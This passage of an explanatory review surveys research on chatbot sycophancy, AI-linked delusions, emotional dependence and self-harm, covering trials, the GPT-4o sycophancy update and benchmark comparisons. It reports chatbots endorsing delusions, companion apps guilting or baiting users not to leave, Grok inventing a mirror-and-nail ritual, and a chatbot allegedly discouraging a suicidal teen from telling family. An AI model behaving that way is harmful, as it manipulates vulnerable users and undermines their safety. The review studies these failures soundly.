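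All of the experiments on people were short and measured beliefs straight after the conversation. Brooks's 300 hours with ChatGPT equal about 1,800 conversations of the length that Frantzi and colleagues used. If every conversation shifted belief by 0.4 points, 25 conversations would carry someone across the whole 11-point scale, so the effect must level off at some point. It may also fade between conversations, but none of these studies measured either possibility.

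The averages may also miss the people most severely affected. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. At that rate, fewer than two of the 2,405 participants in Cheng and colleagues' studies would be expected to show them. An experiment of that size can detect a small change in most people, but not a severe reaction in one in a thousand.

Outside the laboratory, people also choose how long to keep using a chatbot. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' studies rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot for similar questions, and those in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues consistently chose the validating chatbot over the challenging one. People who like being agreed with will therefore get far more agreement, and those who find it irritating will leave. An experiment that gives everyone the same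 ten minutes averages the two groups, so it probably understates the effect on heavy users.

On the other hand, the researchers mostly chose questions on which opinions move easily, such as a minor quarrel or a number puzzle. A settled belief that one is an ordinary accountant should be harder to shift. No experiment has taken anyone from an error like being too sure of a guess about three numbers to one like concluding that the world is a simulation.

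A longer trial might avoid the ethical problem by trying to reduce delusions instead of inducing them. Researchers could randomly assign willing heavy users to their usual chatbot or a version that offers evidence against their ideas as readily as evidence for them, and follow both groups for several months. The second group should have fewer fixed false beliefs if agreement drives the spirals, but the groups should differ much less if illness or the chatbot's own suggestions drive them.

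## Does the same explanation hold for emotional dependence and self-harm?

Reports of harm often group different outcomes under one name. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* lists the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine among the best-known cases of what people call AI psychosis, although their parents' lawsuits are far more about attachment and suicide than about delusion. A chatbot's agreement would have to cause harm differently in each kind of case.

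A user with a false belief can mistake a chatbot's agreement for evidence. In the models and experiments, agreement plays a fairly large role in such beliefs, provided the user already takes the idea seriously and the chatbot finds facts to support it. Emotional attachment doesn't depend on evidence, since a person can know that a chatbot is a program and still miss it. Agreement could feed attachment by making the chatbot easier company than friends who argue back. With self-harm, agreement could make despair or a plan seem reasonable. But a suicidal person can also come to harm without any agreement, because the chatbot misses the danger or talks them out of telling anyone.

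### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they chose. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, compulsive use, and emotional dependence, which meant distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

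On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but in less contact with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes.

People who talked for longer each day ended up lonelier, saw less of others and scored higher on dependence. Participants chose how long to talk, so this is only a correlation, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), found signs that the link runs both ways. People who had less social contact at the start used the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more lost more contact (−0.22). The second correlation is larger but accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variation in how people's social contact changed.

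After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found less loneliness and dependence with either voice than with text. Dependence was 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice than with text, on a scale of 1 to 5. These advantages faded among heavy users, and heavy users of the neutral voice had less contact with people than heavy users of text. Even the comparison between voices and text isn't purely experimental. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4, so adjusting for time compares people who may differ in more than the voice they received.

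The researchers did not vary how much the chatbot agreed, but they did use a model to measure the share of replies that validated the user's feelings. It was 15.5 per cent in text, 10.7 per cent with the engaging voice and 8.7 per cent with the neutral one. If validation were the main source of dependence, text users should have been the most dependent and neutral-voice users the least. Text users did fare worse at average levels of use, but heavy users of the neutral voice had more compulsive use than heavy users of text. Personal conversations were also associated with slightly less dependence than conversations on topics the users chose, while among heavy users non-personal conversations were associated with more. People can apparently come to rely on a chatbot for advice and ideas without much emotional exchange.

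Averages across participants may hide the users who matter most for this question. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and looked closely at about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode. Most of these users almost never showed most of the emotional signals the classifiers looked for, but a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, emotional use stayed flat or declined for most users and rose for a small group. The data can't show whether the chatbot or something in those users' lives caused the increase.

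The trial probably underrepresents people who reacted strongly, since the researchers lost more than half of their 2,539 participants before the end. OpenAI's staff also helped design and analyse both studies, which examined their own product.

### A chatbot that seeks a relationship

A chatbot's voice is only loosely connected to how it treats its user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied that treatment directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. The trait here was relationship-seeking. Its definition included showing a personality and emotions, claiming lived experience, disclosing things about itself and acting as if it cared about the user, but not agreeing with the user.

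Researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions steered towards coldness. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, but people who used the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended (by 6.0 points) and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future (by 5.8 points).

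Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from research on addiction. They found it in 23 per cent of all participants. They estimate that one additional person develops it for every 23 who receive a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional subjects. A month of relationship-seeking conversation made no detectable difference to emotional or social health.

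These effects are modest, most of the people had no problem beforehand, and sadness when a chat ends is far from a clinical addiction. A model that acts as if it cares may also agree more, and the trial didn't vary the two separately. Still, the trial is better evidence than the correlations with heavy use because the researchers assigned the chatbots. Attachment was strongest at a moderate dose, somewhat above the level of a typical model released in 2025.

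The topic of conversation matters too. People assigned to discuss emotional and personal topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics, a much larger gap than the 2.7 points between warm and cold chatbots. But the reliance questions covered things like wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot, which personal conversations naturally invite.

The trial also connects attachment to false belief. After four weeks, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious, though most participants still rejected the idea. A single conversation had no such effect in a separate group. The chatbot's manner had made the belief seem more plausible, even though the chatbot hadn't agreed with it. This could be a source of the conviction, common in the chat logs, that the chatbot was alive.

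*Rethinking AI Psychosis* proposes a link in the same direction, which it calls "existential drift". A person who shares ideas mainly with an agreeable chatbot may still feel that they live in a common reality while their picture of the world becomes increasingly private. This can happen without a delusion or an illness. The proposal is philosophical and has no data behind it, but it describes a way agreement could contribute to dependence that a questionnaire about sadness would miss.

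An agreeable chatbot may also make other people seem less appealing by comparison. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) make this claim in the title of their paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. It would fit with Cheng and colleagues' study, whose participants said they preferred to return to the sycophantic chatbot. If friends come to seem like hard work, a chatbot could displace them without ever asking the user to stay.

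### Contrary results and a longer view

Not every trial finds that companion chatbots are unusually hard to give up. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants, and reports that the word games were more habit-forming in a follow-up four weeks later.

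This counts against the idea that any companion chatbot is addictive. But continuing to play a word game isn't the same as being distressed without it. The trial was also small. If one person in 23 were affected, as in the comparison by Kirk and colleagues, a group of 90 would include only about four such people, too few to detect reliably.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period and people who chose the product for themselves. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later, 108 of whom had stopped using chatbots. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. This fits Fang and colleagues' correlations and has the same weakness, since people whose friendships are failing may keep a chatbot companion for longer. The researchers adjusted for the 63 per cent who didn't return,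 but the adjustment depends on assumptions about why they dropped out.

### Pressure at the moment of leaving

Some companion chatbots also discourage users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular companion apps. On five of them, 37.4 per cent of the replies were attempts to keep the user there, for example through guilt or a hint of something they would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which presents itself as a wellness product, gave no such replies. The users were simulated, although the abstract calls these "real farewells".

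De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each talked for 15 minutes to a companion chatbot the researchers had built, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages per person |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
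| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Role-played grabbing of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

Hinting at something unsaid kept people in the conversation about six times as long as the friendly goodbye did. It worked by making people curious, while the other tactics mostly drew extra messages by making them angry. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that guilt or enjoyment kept people talking. Of those who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely, as they might with a person.

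A chatbot that validated the user's wish to leave would wish them a good day, as the control reply did. The other replies push against that wish and towards an outcome that benefits the company, since these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases. That is close to persuasion in the narrow sense, even though the chatbot offers no argument. The companies may not have instructed their chatbots to do this. A model could learn it from romantic fiction or from training that rewards long conversations, and some popular characters may be possessive by design.

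The extra minute doesn't show dependence, because the participants had just met the chatbot, and in a further experiment the clinging replies made people more likely to say they would quit the app. A lonely user who has talked to a character for months might respond differently, but nobody has shown this experimentally.

Agreement explains less about dependence than about false beliefs. The best evidence points to displays of affection, emotional subjects and the user's own circumstances, though agreement may also make the alternatives to the chatbot less attractive. Setzer's case fits this explanation better than it fits flattery, because the chatbot character opposed his talk of suicide by saying it couldn't live without him.

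### Accepting the pain without accepting the plan

In mental health care, "validation" is the recommended skill of letting people know that their feelings make sense in light of what they have been through. The American 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline teaches the public to ask someone directly about suicide, listen without judgement, help keep them safe, connect them with support and follow up later. The steps after listening depend on it.

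If someone tells a chatbot they can't face another week, it might say that this sounds exhausting and that it is glad they said so, then ask whether they are thinking of suicide and who is nearby. Another reply could begin with the same sympathy but go on to call the wish to die a reasonable decision. Under Li and colleagues' test, only the second reply is sycophantic, because it goes beyond validating a feeling to endorsing a plan, and so gives up caution that the person needs.

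In the donated logs, chatbots acknowledged suicidal users' feelings far more often than they encouraged self-harm, so most of that sympathy was not an endorsement of suicide. Training a chatbot to withhold sympathy could drive away someone who has told nobody else about their suicidal thoughts.

Test results support treating sycophancy and failure to discourage harm as separate behaviours, so a chatbot that doesn't flatter can still leave a suicidal person without help. Of the newer models that *DelusionEval* covers, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, was the least sycophantic, at 9.9 per cent of replies, but it also discouraged harm to the user or others least often, at 5.0 per cent. GPT-5.4 was about twice as sycophantic but discouraged harm in 63.2 per cent of replies. These rates cover every turn in the replayed stretches of conversation, including some where there may have been nothing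 to discourage, so the comparison between models is more informative than either figure alone.

### Safeguards that weaken as the conversation grows

On 26 August 2025, the day Raine's parents sued, OpenAI said in a post titled *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said that its system for blocking harmful content sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

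The company didn't fully explain the weakening. One plausible cause is that developers do much of their safety training on short conversations. Hundreds of messages in a particular tone may influence the next reply more than that training does. If the conversation began as a story, the model may also treat a real crisis as part of the plot. *DelusionEval* reports that a larger Qwen model often justified harmful replies in its reasoning by calling the conversation creative writing, metaphor or role-play.

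In the same test, the researchers measured the effect of length directly by placing extra messages from the original conversation before the stretch they were testing. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent.

Longer conversations seem to have made the chatbots less likely to step in without making them noticeably more sycophantic, so the effect of length gives little reason to treat this failure as sycophancy. *DelusionEval* estimated that effect with a statistical model that accounted for how often earlier replies had already shown each behaviour. For every 100 extra messages, the share of replies that discouraged harm fell by about 4 percentage points, while romantic and other relationship behaviour rose by about 6 and delusional content by about 4. The effects on sycophancy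 and on helping with harm were too small to distinguish from zero.

The newer models may have been imitating the earlier chatbot's words, and the experiment had other limits. The researchers discarded each new reply before the next test, so they didn't measure how a model would behave after hundreds of its own replies. They also left out stored memories, which could help a chatbot recognise a crisis or draw it further into one. In October 2025, OpenAI said that its latest models remained more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations involving difficult scenarios. OpenAI chose both the scenarios and the standard of success, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the experiment's results.

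Discouraging someone from confiding in their family is a separate problem from a weakened safeguard, such as failing to suggest a helpline. In the exchange that Raine's parents quote, the chatbot allegedly actively opposed his wish for a relative to stop him. This is more like the replies that plead with a user not to leave than like agreement, even if the chatbot's offer to be the one who really saw him was flattering.

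Agreement therefore accounts for only some of the alleged failures before these deaths. It can explain replies that treated a wish to die as reasonable. It explains a missed referral only if the chatbot held back to please the user, and it does little to explain advice to keep a secret from family. The public record does not show which of these failures contributed most to any one death.

### Warmth in chatbots that help

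Removing warmth altogether would also remove something that seems to help people. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to either four weeks with Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment, or a waiting list. Among those with depression who used Therabot, symptoms fell by about half on average, clearly more than on the waiting list. Participants rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist.

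A chatbot can easily do better than a waiting list, because almost any regular attention may do some good. Staff also monitored the conversations, which companion apps don't usually do. An older trial, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), used a somewhat better comparison. It gave 70 students either an e-book on depression or two weeks with Woebot, which delivered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy in a friendly scripted conversation. Depression fell in the Woebot group but not in the e-book group.

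Ordinary companion chatbots may also help some people. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and thirty volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group and was less likely to include people whom Replika had failed, but these reports are some evidence that attachment to a chatbot isn't always harmful. Even in Fang and colleagues' trial, people who were more dependent at the start ended up less dependent with the engaging voice than with text.

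Cognitive behavioural therapists can be warm without agreeing with everything a patient believes. They take the patient's distress seriously, then ask for the evidence behind thoughts such as "nobody would miss me". Therabot and Woebot both draw on this approach, so their benefits come from chatbots that were friendly but also helped people question their beliefs. Trials of such chatbots usually exclude people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, for whom a friendly reply that questions nothing is most dangerous.

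## Why do chatbots agree so readily, and do abler ones agree more?

Therabot and Woebot were friendly but still questioned what people told them, so a chatbot can be pleasant without agreeing. Most researchers think chatbots agree so readily because of how developers train them. If they are right, this tendency should vary with what each developer rewarded, however capable the model is. More capable models should generally behave worse if the harms came from persuasive skill.

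### How a rater's preference becomes a habit

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is about to leave his job to sell hot sauce from his kitchen, and asks what it thinks. One reply congratulates him and suggests brand names. Another asks how long he could live on his savings and whether anyone outside his family has bought a bottle. The second reply would serve him better, but the first is nicer to read, and a rater comparing the two won't see what happens to him after he quits.

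Imagine that raters choose the congratulations in 56 of 100 such comparisons. Developers use these choices to train a second model, which gives each reply a score r such that

chance that raters prefer reply 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A 56 per cent preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.24 between the scores. The developers then adjust the chatbot towards high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving far from how it wrote before. In theory the adjustment ends at

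new odds of reply 1 = old odds × e^((r₁ − r₂) / β)

where β (beta) is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot used to give each reply half the time, a strong penalty (β = 1) leaves it congratulating the man 56 per cent of the time. With a weak one (β = 0.1) the figure is about 92 per cent. Real training is messier, but the formula shows how a slight lean among raters can turn into something close to a habit.

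People who rate chatbot replies tend to favor ones that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined about 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They had a language model label how the replies in each pair differed, then estimated how much each difference affected which reply people preferred. Matching the user's views raised a reply's chance of being preferred by roughly six percentage points, other things being equal, which made it one of the better predictors in the data. Raters also favored truthful replies, so the ratings both encouraged and discouraged sycophancy. Newer models have replaced the chatbots in that study, but its explanation, that human ratings partly reward agreement, is still the usual one.

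More recent evidence suggests that people mark down disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable, while the fourth had no added instructions. About 400 people discussed policy questions or worked on emails with one version. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the agreeable versions no higher than the one without added instructions. A developer that trains on user satisfaction therefore has a reason to remove disagreement, even if users don't ask for flattery.

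Ratings may not be the only source of the tendency to agree. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that it is largely in place before the feedback stage. If so, chatbots could learn it from the written examples of good answers that developers use earlier in training, or from human text in general, in which people mostly go along with what someone has just told them.

### The GPT-4o update and its withdrawal

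The best-documented case of training that made a chatbot more agreeable is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising absurd business ideas and congratulating someone who had stopped taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the evening of 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

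In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a post of 29 April, OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's dealings with ChatGPT change over time. A longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explained that the update had added a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations could sometimes make the effect worse.

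In the second post, OpenAI also admitted that its testing had failed. The update had looked good in the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought the model's manner was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and it released the update. Outsiders can't check how OpenAI weighted its reward signals, but the post reflects badly on the company, which is some reason to believe it.

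In this episode, a change in what OpenAI rewarded made the same product much more agreeable within days, and OpenAI did not say that the product had become better at arguing. The update was live for about four days and explains fewer of the reported harms than people often assume. Pierre and Sewell Setzer died long before it and had used other companies' products. Adam Raine died two weeks before it, and Michael Lines attempted suicide four weeks before it. The ordinary GPT-4o of early 2025 was evidently agreeable enough for such harms to occur without the update.

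That version followed several updates. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, a study from the City University of New York and King's College London, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) note that reports of delusions linked to the model were rare until about a year after its release in May 2024, and that by then OpenAI had made it more sycophantic in stages. They add that the rise in reports may partly reflect more press coverage.

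When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The complaints resemble the rater's choice between the two replies about hot sauce, but these users could also cancel their subscriptions.

### Changing the manner and leaving the knowledge alone

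The April update bundled several changes, so it can't show what any one of them did. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher isolated one change in a controlled study published in *Nature* in April 2026. They trained five models, GPT-4o and four open ones, to write in a warmer, more sympathetic style. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on factual and medical questions and on questions about conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user mentioned feeling sad. Their scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed, and training the models to be colder did not cause the same problems.

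Warmth need not make a chatbot more agreeable. Nicholls and colleagues rated the warmth of each reply separately from its danger and found no consistent link between the two across five models. GPT-4o was among the riskiest and also the least warm. The safer models often used their rapport with the user to make a correction easier to accept. Warmth probably increases agreement when developers train for warmth alone.

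Researchers have also begun to find where agreement happens inside a model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to a running internal record that the model uses to produce its next word. Small components called attention heads carry information from one word to another. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used science questions that three small open models answered correctly on their own but got wrong after the user named a wrong answer.

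In one of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B, the answer forms from layer 17 onwards. The user's opinion enters the model's internal representation earlier, at about layer 12, and interferes with the retrieval of the answer. A small set of early attention heads carries the opinion. When the researchers switched those heads off, most of the sycophantic errors disappeared, and accuracy on questions without an opinion fell only slightly. In the other two models, more heads carried the opinion.

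This result supports calling sycophancy a disposition, because the model still had the right answer and gave it once the researchers blocked the pathway carrying the user's opinion. Chen and colleagues also found that simply asking "Are you sure?" works through different attention heads, which suppress the model's first answer. Models may therefore need one remedy for deferring to a user's stated belief and another for backing down when a user expresses doubt. However, the experiments used short factual questions, and a model doesn't store a correct answer about a user's theory of the universe in the same way.

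### What the tests compare

Testing whether abler chatbots reinforce delusions more requires running many models through the same conversations. Several groups have built such tests, which differ mostly in where the user's messages come from.

- A clinician wrote the messages for psychosis-bench, which Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, used on eight models. Its 16 scenarios move over 12 turns from loneliness or curiosity to a plan to act on a delusion.
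- Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from an invented man who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep and slowly becomes psychotic.
- In Spiral-Bench, by the independent researcher Sam Paech, a language model named Kimi K2 plays the user for 20 turns. Hua (2025), in *AI Induced Psychosis*, describes the character as an overeager "seeker" who ends up ranting about delusional beliefs.
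- Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, reused 14 of Spiral-Bench's 30 openings. They ran them through the ordinary ChatGPT website and also through the API, the connection that programmers use.
- Nicholls and colleagues had a researcher play a withdrawn, depressed man called Lee in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. They then gave five models the conversation as if it were their own, followed by test messages.
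- Elaine Shen and colleagues, in *JAMA Psychiatry*, sent single messages to three versions of ChatGPT. According to The Washington Times (2026), they used 79 statements that a person with psychosis might plausibly make and 79 ordinary ones.

*DelusionEval* is the exception, because it replays real conversations.

| Test | Who graded the replies? | Did better | Did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis-bench | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 |
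| Sterna and colleagues | Four psychology students | The Claude 4.5 models | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
| Spiral-Bench, summer 2025 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Two research assistants, checked against GPT-5 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| Nicholls and colleagues | Trained human coders who did not know which model had written a reply | GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o |
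| Shen and colleagues | The research team | GPT-5 | The free version of ChatGPT |
| *DelusionEval* | GPT-5.1 | The GPT-5.4 models | Grok 4.20 |

None of these tests measured persuasive ability, so general ability has to serve as a proxy. That is reasonable only if more capable models are also more persuasive.

### Do abler models do worse?

In some of the table's comparisons, a newer and abler model did better, as GPT-5 did against GPT-4o. These results don't establish that ability protects users, because companies also changed their training between those models and other comparisons don't support that conclusion.

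The clearest evidence comes from the four newer models in the study by Nicholls and colleagues, which were all among their makers' leading products and were released within 23 days of one another in late 2025. On a risk scale from 0 to 3, GPT-5.2 Instant averaged 0.12, Claude Opus 4.5 0.26, Gemini 3 Pro 1.60 and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.91. The models differed too little in general ability to explain a gap that large. The researchers collected only one reply per model for each message, but repeat runs on two messages gave much the same results.

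Comparisons within one company's range are also informative, because its models tend to share a training recipe. These are the shares of replies in *DelusionEval* that endorsed a delusion:

| Company | Smaller or older model | Larger or newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, 18.5% | GPT-4o, 36.7% | Rose |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 36.7% | GPT-5.4, 1.2% | Fell |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Nano, 4.0% | GPT-5.4, 1.2% | Fell |
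| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, 11.9% | Claude Opus 4.7, 12.3% | Hardly changed |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 47.7% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 59.8% | Rose |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 59.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 32.1% | Fell |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-9B, 9.0% | Qwen3.5-397B, 19.4% | Rose |

*DelusionEval* finds no reliable link between these behaviours and a model's size or release date. Reasoning at length before answering, which usually improves performance on hard tasks, also made little difference. Setting GPT-5.4 to reason as much as possible lowered its rate of delusional content by 2.6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues also saw no sign that larger models were safer.

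Earlier studies of general sycophancy had conflicting results on whether larger models are more sycophantic. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), who tested models over several turns, found that larger models gave in less and that models trained to follow instructions gave in more. These results may conflict because size matters less than how developers further train the model.

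Behaviour can change sharply between neighbouring releases, as Anthropic's models did in the month-long test. Claude Sonnet 4 took the man's ideas at face value for all 30 days. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was describing his experiences as a possible sign of illness by day 6. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model of the same generation, did so on day 3, sooner than any other model. The graders were students and each model had only one conversation, but the difference between the two Sonnet models is hard to attribute to grading.

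A chatbot's instructions also affect how readily it agrees, even when its ability is unchanged. In Naveed and Fain's test, GPT-5.4-mini gave correct answers under repeated pressure from the user 59.6 per cent of the time with no added instructions, 81.9 per cent when told to put accuracy first, and 8.7 per cent when told to agree. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), researchers scored users' messages for signs of delusion and had the chatbot's replies take the score into account. This substantially weakened the tendency of delusional language to build up over a conversation.

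The evidence therefore suggests that disposition, more than ability, explains how readily a chatbot endorses a delusion. It is less informative about how much damage each endorsement does. The simulated users never change their minds in response to a good argument, and the scripted ones can't. A chatbot that rarely agreed but argued very persuasively would score well on all these tests. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a flatterer with more facts to choose from misled more people, and no benchmark of chatbot replies could detect that effect.

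### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Some kinds of ability ought to help, because a model has to notice that a user's remarks together suggest an illness before it can respond to the illness. Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues found that the eight models they tested, as a group, did worse when the user hinted at a delusion or a harmful plan than when the user stated it.

But a chatbot can notice signs of a problem without advising the user to step back. In the month-long test, GPT-5.1 Instant first described the man's experiences in clinical terms on day 7 and did so steadily from day 21, but it never suggested that he take a break from talking to it. Neither did GPT-5.1 Thinking, a version that reasons at greater length. Both reassured him a great deal and presented themselves as his helper. The Claude 4.5 models advised him to step back from the chatbot on 23 to 28 of the 30 days.

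Sterna and colleagues treat the failure to send the man elsewhere as a danger in its own right, because he had started to include the chatbot in his delusions. They don't think an earlier response is always better, and they describe Haiku 4.5's reaction on day 3 as premature. Someone who is told he may be ill as soon as he mentions a strange coincidence could switch to a more agreeable chatbot. Either way, the GPT-5.1 models could detect the problem but were not disposed to act on it.

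### Flattery is not the main danger

Nicholls and colleagues scored praise separately from acceptance of a delusion, and found that praise did not consistently accompany dangerous replies. The original May 2024 version of GPT-4o was only mildly flattering, but it took everything the user said at face value. When the user said that someone else had put thoughts into his head, a classic symptom of schizophrenia, it called this a "fascinating development".

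Grok 4.1 Fast went further by adding delusional material of its own, scoring 2.08 out of 3 on this measure, compared with 1.44 for GPT-4o. It told a user who believed his reflection was an evil being to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backwards. It gave another user, who wanted to cut off his family for the sake of a mission, a procedure for blocking their messages and changing his number.

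Grok came up with the nail and the psalm itself, so it did more than agree. But it seems to have followed the kind of story the user was telling. It answered supernatural remarks in supernatural terms and talk of a simulation in the language of system administrators. When a user declared love without any story around it, Grok said plainly that it had no feelings. When the declaration came with a few plot details, including a name for the chatbot, Grok declared its love in return. If Grok had been promoting a position of its own, it would not have changed its answer so easily.

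The conversation with Lee also bears on self-consistency, the largest influence in the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed. All five models received a long record of replies, presented as their own, that encouraged his belief that reality is a simulation. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 without the record to 2.12 with all of it, by which point it was claiming to be conscious. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer as the record grew. They treated the record as evidence that something was wrong, and often took responsibility for the earlier replies before correcting them.

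Training can therefore make a chatbot less likely to stick to what it said earlier, at least when the record is as lurid as Lee's. But in *DelusionEval*, a longer record made delusional content more common. Real conversations drift between topics, and it may be harder for a model to detect when one has gone wrong.

### OpenAI's changes of October 2025

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI said that it had updated GPT-5 on 3 October with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. It claimed that replies now fell short of its standards 65 to 80 per cent less often across several areas. On a set of difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, 92 per cent of the new model's replies passed OpenAI's automated test, compared with 27 per cent for the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians who read replies to such conversations found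 39 per cent fewer bad replies from the new model than from GPT-4o.

Outsiders have confirmed the direction of the change. When Paech tested the chat version of GPT-5 through the API in mid-August, harmful behaviours outweighed protective ones by about ten to one. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, the ratio had reversed. The timing fits OpenAI's account, although the company did not say what it had changed in the API version. Kirgis and colleagues took the result mainly as a warning that a published score can be out of date within weeks.

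Their tests of the ordinary website were less encouraging. GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per reply and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back. In one conversation, the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital, and GPT-5 accepted both claims even though the user kept typing replies.

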